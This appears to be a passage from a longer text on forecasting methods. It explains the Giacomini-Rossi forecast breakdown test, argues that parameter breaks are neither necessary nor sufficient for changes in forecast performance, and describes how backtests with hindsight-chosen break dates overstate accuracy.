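A forecaster with only one model can compare its forecasts with its own past fit. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2009, define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance within the sample. The test works as follows:

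1. Fit the model and calculate its average squared error within the sample.
2. Forecast the next value, and subtract that average from the squared forecast error. The result is the surprise loss.
3. Repeat for each later date.
4. Test whether the average surprise loss is zero. A significantly positive average indicates a breakdown.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend fitting the model only once. Repeatedly re-estimating it adds data from the new regime to the sample, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of error.

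The test detects a change in volatility far better than a change in the average return. Suppose a forecaster fits the share's average on days 1 to 150. After the break, the squared error averages 1.09 instead of 1.00, a surprise loss of 0.09. But the in-sample average squared error has a standard error of about 0.12, so the test would usually fail to detect the break, however many forecasts followed. If volatility doubled instead, the surprise loss would be 3, and about ten forecasts would be enough to detect it.

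Giacomini and Rossi identify instability in the process as a main cause of forecast breakdowns, but a model fitted too closely to its sample will also do worse on new data, so a breakdown does not prove that the parameters changed.

### Whether parameter breaks matter

Rossi goes further and argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. The earlier example, in which a doubled coefficient and a less volatile predictor offset each other, shows they are not sufficient.

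Some apparent pockets of predictability could arise without any break in the predictor's coefficient. Suppose monthly share returns depend on a predictor whose coefficient is always 1, and the remaining noise has a variance of 16. In calm years the predictor's variance is 0.16, so using it lowers the mean squared forecast error by only 1%. In turbulent years its variance is 1.44, and the gain is about 8%. A forecaster would see the predictor start to work and then stop, but a test for a break in the coefficient would correctly find none.

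Rossi concludes that people who care about forecasts should test the forecasts rather than the parameters, using methods that allow for instability. Stock and Watson's results support this, since their tests for instability did not identify when adaptive models would do better.

One objection to this advice is that out-of-sample comparisons can have less statistical power. As Rossi acknowledges, Diebold argued in 2015 that they can waste information, and that a full-sample test may be better for finding out whether a parameter changed. Exact offsets are also unlikely, so a large break in a parameter that matters is still a good reason to expect worse forecasts. Boot and Pick offer a compromise, a test of whether a parameter break is large enough to affect the forecast.

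Neither kind of test removes the delay. A deterioration shows up in forecast errors only after several bad forecasts, and Rossi notes that instabilities are easier to detect in hindsight than at the end of the sample, where forecasters need to know about them. Giacomini and Rossi's 2007 paper includes a sequential test for monitoring two models' relative performance in real time, but it has the same trade-off between delay and false alarms as Page's rule.

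### Backtests across a break

A backtest simulates how a method would have performed on past data. A break method can easily look good in a backtest if it uses break dates estimated from the whole sample.

In the share example, a backtest that uses the true break date changes its forecast on day 150, whereas Page's rule would take about 65 days to detect the change. The backtest therefore omits a loss that even a good monitoring rule would have suffered. It also omits false alarms, because a researcher choosing break dates with hindsight leaves out any they recognise as false.

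Choosing a break date in hindsight can make forecasts look better even if there was no break, because a search for the best split date will always find a stretch of lucky returns next to an unlucky one. A backtest that switches forecasts at that date is using information about the returns it is supposed to predict.

Giacomini and Rossi's 2014 review reports that models fitted to allow for a detected break have not forecast well in practice, because estimates of the break date and the new parameters are imprecise. A backtest that uses break dates estimated from the full sample removes the date error, and one that also uses full-sample parameters removes both errors.

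A valid backtest repeats the entire procedure at every forecast origin, including the break test, the choice of window and number of regimes, and the parameter estimates, using only the data available then. For economic predictors, it uses the figures first published, because later revisions contain information that forecasters did not have. The programming error in the pockets-of-predictability study let in future data through a single step.

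The test period also needs to include several breaks. Ten years of daily data give about 2,500 forecasts, but if breaks come about once a decade, those forecasts show how a method handled only one break. A method that reacts quickly will look excellent if that break lasted and poor if the old regime soon returned.
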